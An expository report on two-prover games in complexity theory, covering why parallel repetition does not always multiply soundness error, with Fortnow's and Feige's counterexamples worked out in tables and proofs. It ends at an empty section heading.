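# Games in which parallel repetition fails to reduce two provers' chance of success as expected

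## What is a two-prover game, and why repeat it in parallel?

A two-prover game is a model of cross-examination from theoretical computer science. A verifier sends one question to each of two cooperating players, the provers, who cannot communicate once they have their questions. The verifier then accepts or rejects the pair of answers by a rule that everyone knows in advance. Parallel repetition means sending each prover n independent questions at once and accepting only if all n pairs of answers pass. Provers who can pass a single test with probability v might be expected to pass all n with probability vⁿ, as if each test were a separate coin toss, but in some games they can do better. In at least one game, they can pass two tests with the same probability as one.

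The usual illustration is a police interrogation. In *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser imagine two suspects trying to convince Scotland Yard that they did not rob a bank. If they are innocent, being questioned in separate rooms helps them, because matching stories are more convincing when the suspects cannot confer. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988), which introduced the model, describes the same scene from the interrogator's side. The suspects have spent a long time preparing a joint alibi, and the interrogator trusts it only because they can neither talk to each other during questioning nor predict the random questions. This report is mostly about guilty suspects and how often they can convince the interrogator.

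### The game and its value

Formally, a two-prover game G consists of finite question sets X and Y, finite answer sets A and B, a probability distribution π over question pairs, and a rule V that marks each combination (x, y, a, b) as a win or a loss. The provers, Alice and Bob, know all of this beforehand and can agree on any strategy in advance. The verifier then draws a pair (x, y) from π and sends x to Alice and y to Bob. Alice sees only x and replies with a, while Bob sees only y and replies with b. V then determines whether they both win or both lose. Because the questions may be correlated, Alice may be able to infer something about y from x, but she gets no other information about it.

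A strategy is a pair of functions, f from X to A and g from Y to B, which settle in advance what each prover will answer to every possible question. The value of the game is the winning probability of the best strategy:

val(G) = max over f and g of Pr[(x, y, f(x), g(y)) wins], with (x, y) drawn from π.

The following example is adapted from a construction in *Label Cover and 2-Prover 1-Round Game* (O'Donnell and Chen, 2005). The provers claim that a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that its variables can be set to true or false so that all of its clauses are true. Each clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations. The verifier picks a clause at random and asks Alice for values of its three variables that make it true. The verifier asks Bob for the value of one of those three variables, also chosen at random. The provers win if Alice's values make the clause true and she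 and Bob give the same value for his variable.

If the formula is satisfiable, Alice and Bob agree on a satisfying assignment and win every time, so the value is 1. If it is unsatisfiable, Bob's answers form a fixed assignment, which must violate some clause. Whenever the verifier picks a violated clause, Alice has to contradict Bob on at least one of its three variables, and the verifier checks that variable with probability at least 1/3. For example, if the formula consists of all eight possible clauses on three variables, every assignment violates exactly one clause, so the value is 1 − (1/8)(1/3) = 23/24.

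That number is the test's soundness error on this formula, the highest probability with which provers can make the verifier accept a false claim. For any one false claim, the soundness error equals the value of the corresponding game. An error of 23/24 is poor, because the verifier catches the lie only about one time in 24. Ben-Or and colleagues required an error below 1/3, and Fortnow and colleagues required one that shrinks exponentially with the length of the input. Both teams could choose their thresholds freely because a verifier can reduce the error by repeating the test.

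Tossing coins does not raise the provers' best chance of winning. Holenstein gives the short proof in *Parallel Repetition*. Suppose that Alice and Bob share a random string r and let their answers depend on it. Their winning probability is the average, over all r, of their winning probability with r fixed. Some string does at least as well as this average, so the provers could agree on that string beforehand and not toss coins at all. Private coins are a special case, since Alice can read one half of the shared string and Bob the other. The argument does not cover provers who measure a shared entangled quantum state. As Raz points out in *Parallel Repetition of Two Prover Games*, such provers beat val(G) in some games, which is one way of stating Bell's theorem.

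### Many games in one batch

In the n-fold parallel repetition Gⁿ, the verifier draws n question pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) independently from π and sends the whole list x₁, …, xₙ to Alice and the whole list y₁, …, yₙ to Bob. Each prover replies with n answers. The provers win Gⁿ only if they win all n games, which are called coordinates. Gⁿ is also a two-prover game, with longer questions and answers, so the same definition of value applies.

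The verifier treats the n copies independently, but the provers need not. Alice's answer in coordinate 5, for example, may depend on all n of her questions. An answer that depends on questions from other coordinates is called a linked answer, and most of the provers' strategies use them. If X and A have two elements each, Alice has 4 strategies for a single game, so she has 16 ways of playing two games separately. But there are 4⁴ = 256 functions from her pair of questions to her pair of answers, and each of the other 240 gives at least one linked answer.

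The value val(Gⁿ) is at least val(G)ⁿ, because Alice and Bob can play the best single-game strategy separately in each coordinate. The question pairs are independent, so the wins are too, and the provers win every coordinate with probability val(G)ⁿ.

For the upper bound, take any strategy for Gⁿ. Provers who face a single copy of G can use it to play that game. Before the game, they use shared randomness to draw n − 1 dummy question pairs from π. When the real questions arrive, Alice puts hers in coordinate 1, fills the other coordinates with her halves of the dummy pairs, computes her answers under the Gⁿ strategy, and sends only the first. Bob does the same. Their two lists of questions have the same joint distribution as in Gⁿ, so they win the single game with the same probability that the original strategy wins coordinate 1. This probability is at most val(G), because shared randomness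 cannot raise the provers' chance of winning G above val(G). Winning Gⁿ requires winning every coordinate, including the first, so val(Gⁿ) ≤ val(G).

The same argument works for every other coordinate, so the provers win any given coordinate with probability at most val(G), however they link their answers. They can gain from the batch only by making their wins coincide, so that they tend to win all the games or lose several at once. For a game of value 1/2 played twice, the two bounds place the provers' best chance of winning both games between 1/4 and 1/2.

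### When the error does multiply

The guess vⁿ is correct for sequential repetition, where the verifier waits for both answers in one game before sending the questions for the next. Oliva Valls (2007), in *Parallel Repetition Theorem and Unique Games*, proves this for provers without memory, whose winning probability factors into n separate sums. Provers with memory do no better, but the proof must also account for earlier games.

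Suppose that i − 1 games are over, and let h be the complete record of them, with every question and answer on both sides. Be generous and show h to both provers; they may even confer about it. The verifier now draws (xᵢ, yᵢ) afresh, so whatever h contains, the new pair still has distribution π. With h fixed, Alice's answer depends only on xᵢ and Bob's only on yᵢ. That is an ordinary strategy for G, and it wins with probability at most val(G). This holds for every possible h, including all those in which the provers have won every game so far. Writing Wᵢ for the event that they win game i,

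Pr[Wᵢ | W₁, …, Wᵢ₋₁] ≤ val(G) for every i.

The probability of winning all n games is the product of these n conditional probabilities, so it is at most val(G)ⁿ. The provers reach this bound by playing their best strategy in each game. In the example with eight clauses, the verifier needs 109 rounds to bring the error below 1%.

The guess is also correct if the verifier asks everything at once but uses a fresh pair of provers for each game, so that each of the 2n provers sees a single question. The provers may plan together and share a random string. For any fixed value of that string, the outcome of game i depends only on (xᵢ, yᵢ). Since the n question pairs are independent, the probability of winning all n games is a product of n numbers, each at most val(G). Averaging over the random string preserves the bound val(G)ⁿ. The difficulty therefore comes from the same prover seeing several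 questions before answering any, not from asking them simultaneously.

### The step that fails

In parallel repetition, a single pair of provers receives all n questions at once. As in the sequential proof, the probability of winning every round is the product of the conditional probabilities, and the unconditional probability Pr[Wᵢ] is at most val(G). But the bound on Pr[Wᵢ | W₁, …, Wᵢ₋₁] no longer follows.

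In sequential play, the provers finish games 1 to i − 1 before the verifier draws (xᵢ, yᵢ), so winning those games carries no information about the new questions. In parallel play, Alice can use xᵢ, and Bob yᵢ, when choosing their answers in coordinate 1. Whether they win coordinate 1 can then depend on xᵢ and yᵢ, so conditioning on that win can change the distribution of the questions in coordinate i. In the proof of the upper bound, the questions in the other coordinates were only a source of shared randomness, which the provers could have produced themselves. After conditioning, this may no longer be true, because those questions can carry information about xᵢ and yᵢ.

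Suppose, for instance, that some strategy wins coordinate 1 exactly when x₁ = y₂. Alice learns nothing about y₂ from x₁ alone, but if they win coordinate 1, x₁ equals Bob's second question. She does not know whether they have won coordinate 1, but she may as well choose her second answer as if they had, because if they have lost it, they have lost the whole batch whatever she answers.

A single prover in a one-round game has no comparable advantage. No question is hidden from it, and its best reply to each question doesn't depend on the others in the batch, so the error falls to exactly vⁿ. In 1988, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser assumed that the error would fall in the same way with two provers, but they later withdrew the claims that relied on this assumption.

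### Why one round with two provers is worth having

Sequential repetition is safe but takes n rounds, and the provers must stay isolated during each one. Using fresh provers for each repetition multiplies the number of parties that the verifier has to keep apart. Parallel repetition adds neither rounds nor provers, and Braverman and Minzer (2026), in *Parallel Repetition for k-Player XOR Games*, still give this as its main purpose. Dwork, Feige and colleagues (1993), in *Low communication 2-prover zero-knowledge proofs for NP*, mention a proposal to enforce isolation by placing the provers so far apart, and keeping the exchange so short, that they have no time to pass a message.

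Secrecy is another reason to repeat games in parallel. A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it beyond the truth of the claim. Formally, an efficient program called a simulator must be able to produce conversations with the same distribution as the real ones without access to the provers, even when the verifier cheats. Ben-Or and colleagues built two-prover zero-knowledge proofs for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, without unproven cryptographic assumptions. They also stated that these proofs remain zero-knowledge when run in parallel. According to Feige and Kilian's *Two Prover Protocols* (1994), the algebraic methods then available for reducing the error within one round did not preserve this property, because the provers had to reveal additional information. Parallel repetition can preserve it if the verifier checks each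 copy separately, but it does not do so for every protocol. Holmgren, Lombardi and Rothblum showed in *Fiat–Shamir via List-Recoverable Codes* that, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds, a classic one-prover proof that a graph can be coloured with three colours is not zero-knowledge when repeated in parallel.

The most far-reaching use is in hardness of approximation, the study of problems for which even a roughly optimal solution is hard to find. As O'Donnell and Chen stress, a one-round, two-prover game is the same thing as a network of constraints. Each question is a variable, each answer is a possible value for it, and each question pair is a constraint between two variables. A strategy is then an assignment of values, and val(G) is the largest fraction of constraints, weighted by π, that any assignment satisfies. The PCP theorem, a central result of complexity theory, shows how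 to efficiently translate logical formulas into games with answers of constant length, where the value is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0.99 if it is not. Telling these two cases apart is therefore as hard as any problem in NP.

A gap between 1 and 0.99 is too narrow for many purposes. By Raz's parallel repetition theorem, the value falls exponentially in n whenever val(G) is below 1, so a constant number of repetitions brings a value of 0.99 below any fixed threshold. The repeated game still has one round and two provers, so it is still a network of two-variable constraints. Raz lists Håstad's optimal hardness results for 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many three-variable clauses as possible, among the theorems that start from this wider gap. *Parallel Repetition From Fortification* notes that k repetitions raise the size of the game to the k-th power, so researchers mostly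 keep k constant. The eight-clause example has 24 question pairs, and ten parallel copies have about 6 × 10¹³.

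## What did Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser claim, and what refuted it?

The 1988 conference paper by Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser was about what several provers can prove to a verifier at all, and parallel repetition came into it only as a tool. In the journal version of 1994, Fortnow and colleagues describe what they had claimed and why they withdrew it. Both claims were about saving rounds. A round is one set of messages from the verifier to some or all of the provers, followed by their replies. The claims concern languages, which in complexity theory are sets of strings, such as the set of all satisfiable formulas. A proof for a language convinces the verifier that a given string belongs to it. The paper had claimed that:

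- every language with a single-prover proof, however many rounds it takes, also has a proof with two provers and one round;
- every language with a multi-prover proof has a proof with three provers and two rounds.

In his doctoral thesis, *Complexity-Theoretic Aspects of Interactive Proof Systems*, Fortnow (1989) writes these as IP(1, poly) ⊆ IP(2, 1) and IP(poly, poly) = IP(3, 2). The first entry in each bracket is the number of provers and the second is the number of rounds. "Poly" means any number up to a polynomial in the input length.

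Compressing a proof in this way tends to leave a large soundness error. The KTH course notes *Probabilistic Games* show why with a related construction that removes provers instead of rounds. The verifier replaces k provers with two, sending all k questions to one prover and one of those questions, chosen at random, to the other. It then checks that the two provers agree on that question. If the claim is false, the first prover usually has to disagree with the second on at least one question, but the verifier may pick that question with a probability of only 1/k. The verifier therefore catches cheating provers only some of the time, whereas Fortnow and colleagues required an error below 2⁻ⁿ on inputs of length n.

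Sequential repetition would reduce the error but add back the rounds that the construction had saved, so the 1988 proofs ran the compressed protocols in parallel. Fortnow and colleagues had assumed that parallel runs behave independently as long as the provers cannot use the protocol to communicate with each other. Babai and Moran had shown that this is true for one prover, but Fortnow and colleagues later called the assumption "fallacious" for several provers. The thesis had already reported the problem in 1989, one year after the conference paper.

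### How later writers restate the claim

Later accounts usually shorten this story. O'Donnell and Chen write that the 1988 paper claimed val(Gⁿ) = val(G)ⁿ. Holenstein describes the claim as a conjecture that val(Gⁿ) ≤ val(G)ⁿ and cites the 1994 paper. The equality and the inequality are equivalent because val(Gⁿ) is never below val(G)ⁿ.

The mistake was to assume independence, from which the equation does follow. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser withdrew two theorems about provers and rounds whose proofs had relied on the equation without proving it. A single game with val(G²) > val(G)² refutes the equation but only leaves the theorems unproved, so they may still be true. Fortnow conjectured in his thesis that they were, though he expected the proofs to need new techniques.

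The equation was also stronger than the proofs needed. The authors wrote that they had to "somehow decrease" the error by running certain protocols in parallel. A slower decrease than val(G)ⁿ would have been enough if a polynomial number of copies still brought the error below 2⁻ⁿ. In 1989 nobody could prove even that for games in general.

### Fortnow's game

The counterexample first appeared in the thesis, and the 1994 paper reprints it. The verifier tosses two fair coins to get independent bits x and y, then sends x to Alice and y to Bob. Each replies with one bit, a from Alice and b from Bob. They win if

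(x OR a) ≠ (y OR b),

where OR gives 0 if both bits are 0 and 1 otherwise.

The provers win when Alice's final bit, x OR a, differs from Bob's final bit, y OR b. A prover who receives a 1 has the final bit 1 whatever the answer, while a prover who receives a 0 can choose the final bit freely, since it equals the answer. The difficulty is that neither prover knows which bit the other received.

Each prover has four possible strategies, which makes 16 pairs. The answer to question 1 doesn't affect the result, so only four pairs need checking, one for each combination of answers to question 0. The table lists their results for each question pair (x, y).

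| Answer to question 0 (Alice, Bob) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | loss | win | win | loss | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | win | win | loss | loss | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | win | loss | win | loss | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | loss | loss | loss | loss | 0 |

No strategy can win on (1, 1), where both final bits are 1, and every strategy also loses on at least one of the other three question pairs, so the value of the game is 1/2.

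### Two copies at once

Now the verifier sends Alice two bits, x₁ and x₂, and sends Bob y₁ and y₂. If the provers play the two games separately, they win both with probability 1/4. Fortnow gives a better strategy, in which each prover answers 0 in both games if its two question bits are both 0, and answers 1 in both games otherwise.

Under this strategy, Alice's final bits are 0, 0 if she received two zeros, and 1, 1 otherwise. The same goes for Bob. The provers win both games if exactly one of them received two zeros, and in every other case they lose both. Alice receives two zeros with probability 1/4 and Bob independently fails to with probability 3/4, or the other way round, so the chance of winning both games is

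2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8.

With Fortnow's strategy, the provers win both games with probability 3/8, rather than the expected 1/4. They win each individual game with probability only 3/8, compared with the 1/2 they would have by playing the games separately. But they always win the second game when they win the first, whereas with separate play they would do so only half the time.

Fortnow's strategy helps because it makes each prover's two final bits equal, so a single disagreement between the provers wins both games. When they play the games separately and always answer 0, their final bits are their question bits, which must differ independently in each game. Under Fortnow's strategy the provers disagree with probability 3/8, compared with 1/2 in a single game, because each prover's final bits are 0 only a quarter of the time.

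### Why 3/8 is the best possible

Fortnow's strategy shows only that val(G²) is at least 3/8. A short count shows that no strategy does better.

The four question bits have 16 equally likely combinations. The provers cannot win if either coordinate has the question pair (1, 1). Each coordinate has three other possible question pairs, so 3 × 3 = 9 combinations are winnable.

These nine combinations form three groups of three, one for each question pair in the second coordinate. Within a group, x₂ and y₂ are fixed, so Alice's first answer can depend only on x₁ and Bob's only on y₁. The provers therefore play the first coordinate with one of the four strategies in the table, though the strategy may differ between groups. Every row of the table contains at most two wins, so in each group the provers lose the first coordinate, and therefore the batch, in at least one of the three combinations.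 They can win at most 3 × 2 = 6 of the 16 combinations, which is 3/8.

The count also shows why the value drops from 1/2 to 3/8. Suppose that the verifier never draws the hopeless pair (1, 1) and draws each of the other three with probability 1/3. By the table, the value of this modified game is 2/3. Played twice, it has nine equally likely combinations, of which the provers can win six, so its value is still 2/3. In Fortnow's original game, the second copy therefore lowers the provers' chance of winning only because the verifier might draw (1, 1) in that copy too. Theверifier draws a different pair with probability 3/4, so the value is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8.

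Holenstein presents this modified game, which Feige and Lovász had also considered, and describes the winning strategy differently. Each prover answers each game with the question bit from the other game, which makes the link between the coordinates plain. Alice sets a₁ = x₂ and a₂ = x₁, so both of her final bits are x₁ OR x₂, as under Fortnow's rule. Feige's game, which has value 1/2 whether the provers play it once or twice, has the same link between coordinates.

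Holenstein proves that the modified game's value is still 2/3 if the provers are not limited to a shared plan but can use any joint behaviour in which neither prover's answers reveal the other's question, including measurements on a shared entangled state. Let p be the probability that Alice answers 0 to question 0, and q the same probability for Bob. On (0, 1), Bob's final bit is 1, so the provers win with probability at most p. On (1, 0), they win with probability at most q. On (0, 0), one of them has to answer 1, so they win with probability at most (1 − p) + (1 − q). These bounds add up to 2, and each question pair has probability 1/3, so the provers win with probability at most 2/3. The argument needs only that p does not depend on Bob's question and q does not depend on Alice's. The bound also holds for two copies, because repeating a game cannot raise this kind of value either.

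### Longer batches

Fortnow and colleagues give an upper bound of (3/4)ⁿ for n copies. The verifier rejects whenever any coordinate contains the pair (1, 1), and the probability that none does is (3/4)ⁿ. The grouping argument improves this bound slightly. For any fixed questions in the other coordinates, the provers lose on at least one of the three winnable pairs in the first coordinate, so val(Gⁿ) is at most (2/3)(3/4)ⁿ.

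For a lower bound when n is even, the provers can divide the n copies into n/2 pairs and play Fortnow's strategy separately in each pair. The pairs are independent, so the provers win all n copies with probability (3/8) to the power n/2, or about 0.612ⁿ. In the long run, their chance of success per copy is therefore between 0.612 and 0.75, instead of 0.5. With 20 copies, playing each copy separately succeeds about once in a million attempts, and Fortnow's strategy succeeds about once in 18,000.

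Linking games in pairs gives the provers a better success rate per game than linking them in larger blocks. If they apply the same rule to blocks of k games, answering 0 throughout only if all k question bits are 0, they win a block with probability 2 × 2⁻ᵏ × (1 − 2⁻ᵏ). For a block of three this is 7/32, which beats the 3/16 from one linked pair and one separate game. But it is equivalent to winning each game independently with probability about 0.603, compared with 0.612 for pairs, and this rate falls further as the blocks grow. A single block of all n games wins with probability just under 2 × 2⁻ⁿ, which is just under twice the probability from separate play.

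A verifier who wants an error below 1% would need seven copies of this game if the multiplication rule held. Even nine are too few, because provers who divide them into three pairs and a block of three succeed 1.15% of the time. The upper bound shows that fifteen are enough, so repetition still works for this game, but it takes more copies than the rule predicts.

In 1994, Fortnow and colleagues left open whether repetition could be useless, or nearly so, in some other game. They could not prove that m parallel runs always make the error exponentially small in m, but they had found no counterexample, and they listed the question as an open problem. Feige and Lovász conjectured that the error does shrink exponentially for every game with a value below 1, and Raz later proved this as the parallel repetition theorem.

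### How the withdrawn results came back

Well before the journal version appeared, other researchers had proved both of the 1988 claims by different means, and had proved the second in a stronger form. They first had to find out how much provers can prove. O'Donnell recalls in *A history of the PCP Theorem* that most people had regarded interactive proofs, even with several provers, as a slight extension of NP. The 1988 paper had encouraged this view by correctly proving that standard techniques could not show that several provers can prove every statement of the kind "this formula is unsatisfiable". According to Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, even trying to show this took considerable courage after that result.

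A series of e-mail announcements between November 27, 1989 and January 17, 1990 overturned this view. By the end, researchers knew that a single prover can prove exactly the languages in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They also knew that two or more provers can prove exactly the languages in NEXP, the problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

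Given these results, a one-round, two-prover proof for every language in PSPACE was enough to restore the first round-saving claim. *The Polynomial Hierarchy is Provable by Two Provers in One Round* (1989) gave such proofs for the polynomial hierarchy, a class smaller than PSPACE that contains NP and is probably much larger than NP. Cai, Condon and Lipton (1991), in *PSPACE is provable by two provers in one round*, then covered all of PSPACE, with an exponentially small error. They, too, reduced the error by parallelizing two-prover proofs, but they proved that their method was correct.

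The second claim needed the same for NEXP. The starting point was the protocol that Babai, Fortnow and Lund devised for that class in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*. The protocol takes many rounds, but it has a lot of algebraic structure that an arbitrary game lacks.

The protocol turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "A and B" becomes the product AB, and "not A" becomes 1 − A, so that a formula turns into a polynomial. The claim that a formula with m variables is never true becomes the claim that a certain sum with 2ᵐ terms equals zero. The verifier cannot add up so many terms and instead removes one variable per round:

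1. The prover states a polynomial in one variable, which is supposed to be the sum over all the variables that remain after it.
2. The verifier adds the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 and checks that the total matches the value carried over from the previous round.
3. The verifier substitutes a random number for the variable and carries the result over to the next round.

Two different polynomials of degree d agree in at most d places, so a prover who states a false polynomial will almost certainly have to defend a false value in the next round, and so on until no variables are left. The verifier then needs the original polynomial's value at just one random point. In the proof for NEXP, the verifier cannot compute that value, so it questions provers to get it and also tests whether their answers come from something close to a low-degree polynomial.

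Babai and colleagues show that if the random numbers come from a set of size kdm, a false sum passes with probability at most 1/k plus the fraction of points at which the answers differ from a low-degree polynomial. The verifier can make 1/k as small as desired in a single run by drawing from a larger set. Fortnow's game has two question bits and no set to enlarge, so repetition is the only way to make it harder.

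Where Babai and colleagues used repetition, they ran the rounds in sequence. One of their steps catches cheating provers with probability only n⁻ᶜ, for some constant c, so the verifier repeats it nᶜ⁺¹ times to bring the error below e⁻ⁿ. As in the general argument for sequential repetition, the bound holds for each round whatever happened in earlier ones. The 1988 proofs relied on the same property for parallel rounds without justifying it.

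Cai, Condon, Lipton, Lapidot, Shamir, Feige and Lovász then modified the protocol in a series of papers, until every language in NEXP had a proof with two provers, one round and an exponentially small error. Fortnow and colleagues point out that this is stronger than their original claim, which had allowed three provers and two rounds. The 1988 paper had correctly proved that several provers are exactly as powerful as a long table of answers, fixed in advance, which the verifier can consult at a few places, and the proof for NEXP depends on this theorem.

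The 1988 mistake invalidated the method, but the results it was meant to prove turned out to be true. Those results guarantee that each language has some one-round proof, possibly one designed for the purpose. They do not show how to compress a given protocol or how quickly its error falls when a verifier runs many copies at once. In 1994 Fortnow and colleagues still listed the general question of parallelizing protocols as open, because the new proofs had avoided it by using special properties of one protocol.

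## How can two provers win two games as often as one?

Without the question pair (1, 1), Fortnow's game has value 2/3 whether the provers play it once or twice. But removing that pair correlates the questions, so a prover who receives a 1 knows that the other received a 0. *On the Success Probability of the Two Provers in One-Round Proof Systems* (Feige, 1991) describes a game in which the two questions are independent coin tosses and the value is still the same for one copy as for two, at 1/2.

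### The rules

The verifier tosses two fair coins to choose bits x and y, then sends x to Alice and y to Bob. Each prover answers 0, 1 or "pass". They win if exactly one of them passes and the other names the passer's bit. For example, if Alice has a 1 and Bob has a 0, they win only if Alice passes and Bob answers 1, or if Bob passes and Alice answers 0.

Schmidt, Storgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Guess Your Neighbor's Input*, describe this as a choice between two simpler games. In one, Alice has to guess Bob's bit, and in the other, Bob has to guess Alice's. A prover who passes leaves the guess to the other. The provers have to choose the same game without conferring during play. If each tossed one coin to decide whether to pass and another to decide what to guess, exactly one of them would pass half the time, and the guess would be right in half of those cases, so they would win with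 probability 1/4. They can ensure that exactly one of them passes by agreeing beforehand that Alice will. Bob then has to guess the result of a fair coin toss, so they win with probability 1/2.

O'Donnell and Chen state the rules differently. Each prover makes a statement about one of the two coins: "Alice got 0", "Alice got 1", "Bob got 0" or "Bob got 1". They win if they both make the same statement and it is true. Feige's own name for the game was "non-interactive agreement", according to Dinur and Steurer (2013), in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, and it suits this version better. The two versions are the same game with the answers relabelled:

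| Answer in the first version | Alice's statement | Bob's statement |
|---|---|---|
| pass | the truth about her own coin | the truth about his own coin |
| 0 | "Bob got 0" | "Alice got 0" |
| 1 | "Bob got 1" | "Alice got 1" |

If Alice passes and Bob correctly names her bit, the table turns their answers into the same true statement about Alice's coin. If both pass or neither does, their statements are about different coins, so they lose, as they should.

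The table has no entry for a prover who makes a false statement about their own coin. Schmidt and colleagues point out that such a statement always loses. The provers know their own coins, so they can always tell the truth instead. The two versions therefore have the same value. The same is true for any number of copies, because the provers can translate their answers one coordinate at a time.

### Why the value is 1/2

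The provers can win half the time if Alice always passes and Bob always answers 0, since they then win whenever x is 0. *A Survey of Parallel Repetition and Projection Games* instead has Alice pass and Bob answer with his own bit, so they win exactly when x = y. Bob's guess is no better than before, because his coin carries no information about Alice's, but answering with his own bit will matter when there are two games.

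O'Donnell and Chen sketch the upper bound in one sentence, saying that one prover always has to guess a coin toss they know nothing about. The idea is right but incomplete, because the provers can let their coins determine who guesses. Suppose each prover passes on a 0 and answers 0 on a 1. If the coins differ, the prover with the 0 passes, the prover with the 1 answers 0, and they win. If the coins match, they lose, because either both pass or neither does. This strategy also wins half the time, though neither prover has a fixed role. A full proof has to show that no strategy of this kind does better.

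A course blog post, *11/07 lecture -- the Feige NA counterexample* (2005), gives such a proof for the version with statements, which we restate here in terms of passing. If neither prover ever passes, they never win, so we can assume that at least one of them passes on some question. The rules treat Alice and Bob alike, and 0 and 1 alike, so we can also assume that Alice passes on 0. We now consider Bob's answer to either of his two questions.

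- If Bob answers 0, they lose when x = 1, because he has named the wrong bit.
- If Bob answers 1 or passes, they lose when x = 0, because Alice passes and only the answer 0 from Bob would win.

In both cases, the provers lose for at least one of Alice's two bits. This holds for each of Bob's questions, so they lose on at least two of the four equally likely question pairs, and the value is exactly 1/2.

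Rao and Moharrami (2010), in *Lecture 10 + additional notes*, give a shorter argument. Suppose that the provers win on both (0, 0) and (0, 1). Alice gives the same answer in both cases, and it cannot be a guess at Bob's bit, because it would be wrong in one of them. She must therefore pass when her bit is 0, and Bob must answer 0 whichever bit he receives. But then they lose whenever Alice's bit is 1. The same reasoning applies if they win on both (1, 0) and (1, 1). So if the provers win both pairs with one value of Alice's bit, they lose both pairs with the other, and they never win more than two of the four. Each prover has nine strategies, and of the 81 combinations, 20 win half the time and none does better.

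### The strategy for two games

Now the verifier sends x₁ and x₂ to Alice and y₁ and y₂ to Bob. Feige's strategy is:

- Alice passes in game 1 and answers x₁ in game 2.
- Bob answers y₂ in game 1 and passes in game 2.

In game 1, Alice passes, so they win if Bob's answer, y₂, equals her bit, x₁. In game 2, Bob passes, so they win if Alice's answer, x₁, equals his bit, y₂. These are the same condition. The other two bits, x₂ and y₁, make no difference, because the provers ignore them. That leaves four combinations, each with probability 1/4:

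| x₁ | y₂ | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | win | win |
| 0 | 1 | loss | loss |
| 1 | 0 | loss | loss |
| 1 | 1 | win | win |

The provers win both games with probability 1/2. They cannot do better, because val(G²) is never above val(G), which is 1/2. The value of the repeated game is therefore 1/2, whereas it would be 1/4 if the error multiplied.

In the version with statements, both provers always talk about Alice's coin in game 1 and Bob's coin in game 2. Each prover tells the truth about their own coin and guesses that the other coin landed the same way. If x₁ and y₂ are both 1, Alice and Bob each state that both coins were 1, and all their statements are true. If x₁ is 1 and y₂ is 0, Alice states that both coins were 1 and Bob states that both were 0, so they disagree in both games.

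If the provers played the two games separately, they would win both with probability 1/4, exactly one with probability 1/2, and neither with probability 1/4. The average number of wins is one, and it is the same under Feige's strategy. But under Feige's strategy they never win exactly one game, so they win both with probability 1/2. Fortnow's strategy for his own game also makes the wins coincide but, unlike Feige's, it lowers the chance of winning each game.

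### What the strategy needs

Both guesses have to be linked. Suppose Bob still answers y₂ in game 1, but Alice always answers 0 in game 2. They win game 1 if x₁ = y₂ and game 2 if y₂ = 0, so they win both only if x₁ and y₂ are both 0, which has probability 1/4. If only Alice links her answer, the probability is also 1/4.

The provers also have to swap roles between the games. If Alice passed in both, Bob would have to name x₁ and x₂. These are coin tosses, independent of each other and of everything he has received, so he would get both right with probability 1/4 whatever he did. With the roles swapped, Bob has to guess x₁ and Alice has to guess y₂. Each prover holds the bit that the other must guess. If each uses that bit as their own guess, both guesses are right or both are wrong.

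The two guessing games that Schmidt and colleagues identify show this in its simplest form. In the first, the verifier tosses a coin and shows it only to Bob, and Alice has to name the result. In the second, the roles are swapped. Repeating either game on its own lowers the value as expected, to exactly 2⁻ⁿ for n copies, because the guesser has to name n unseen coins. But if the verifier plays one copy of each game at the same time, Alice and Bob each see one coin. Each can name their own coin as a guess at the other's, and they win both games whenever the coins match, which happens with probability 1/2. Feige's game lets the provers choose a guessing game in each coordinate. This choice doesn't help them in a single game, but with two coordinates they can choose one of each, which raises their chance of winning both from 1/4 to 1/2.

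The example also rules out a natural way of proving that repetition works. Such a proof would show that adding a copy of a game G to any other game H multiplies the provers' chance of success by at most some factor that depends only on G and is below 1 whenever val(G) is. Dinur and Steurer point out that if G and H are both copies of Feige's game, the chance is 1/2 both before and after adding G, so the factor could not be below 1. They suggest that this may have discouraged people from looking for quantities that multiply. Their own proof, for a special class of games, avoids the problem by bounding a different quantity that is never smaller than the value.

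### Why this is not communication

The course blog post about this game followed "a little confusion in class." The game is confusing because whenever Bob names Alice's bit correctly, Alice also names his correctly, which makes it look as if one had passed the other a message.

Neither prover has learned anything about the other's bits. Alice's answers depend only on x₁, so they would be the same whatever the verifier had sent Bob. Given everything she has seen, y₂ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so her guess is right half the time. The same is true of Bob. If the verifier scored each game separately over many batches, the provers would win each about half the time, just as they would if they had played the games separately. The verifier would have to compare the two results within each batch to see that the provers win or lose both games together.

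Rao and Moharrami use the conditional probability Pr[W₂ | W₁], which is 1 here instead of 1/2, to explain why the provers seem to communicate. They write that the strategy lets the provers communicate "in some sense", but only if we consider just the cases in which they win game 1. Alice's guess is right in all of those cases and wrong whenever they lose game 1, so her overall success rate is still one half.

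Alice does not need to know whether the provers have won game 1. If the verifier sent all four questions but announced the result of game 1 before asking for the answers to game 2, Alice could win game 2 every time by changing her guess after a loss. But the provers would win both games no more often than before.

The provers do need Bob to see both of his questions before he answers either. In sequential repetition, they could still give three of the strategy's four answers, because two are passes and Alice's answer in game 2 uses a question from an earlier game. But Bob could not give his answer in game 1, because he would have to give it before the verifier had tossed the coin for y₂. Without that answer, their chance of winning both games falls back to 1/4.

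## What happens when Feige's game is repeated more than twice?

A second copy of Feige's game does not lower the provers' best chance of success, but further copies do. For an even number n of games, that chance is 2 to the power −n/2, which is 1/4 for four games and 1/8 for six. If the chances for each game multiplied, half as many games would be enough to lower it this far. O'Donnell and Chen credit the formula to Feige's 1991 paper. In October 2025, Schmidt and colleagues proved that it also holds for provers who share an entangled quantum state, and even for non-signalling provers, who can use any joint behaviour in which neither prover's answers reveal the other's question. They also found that the best chance of success for three games is 5/16.

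### An even number of games

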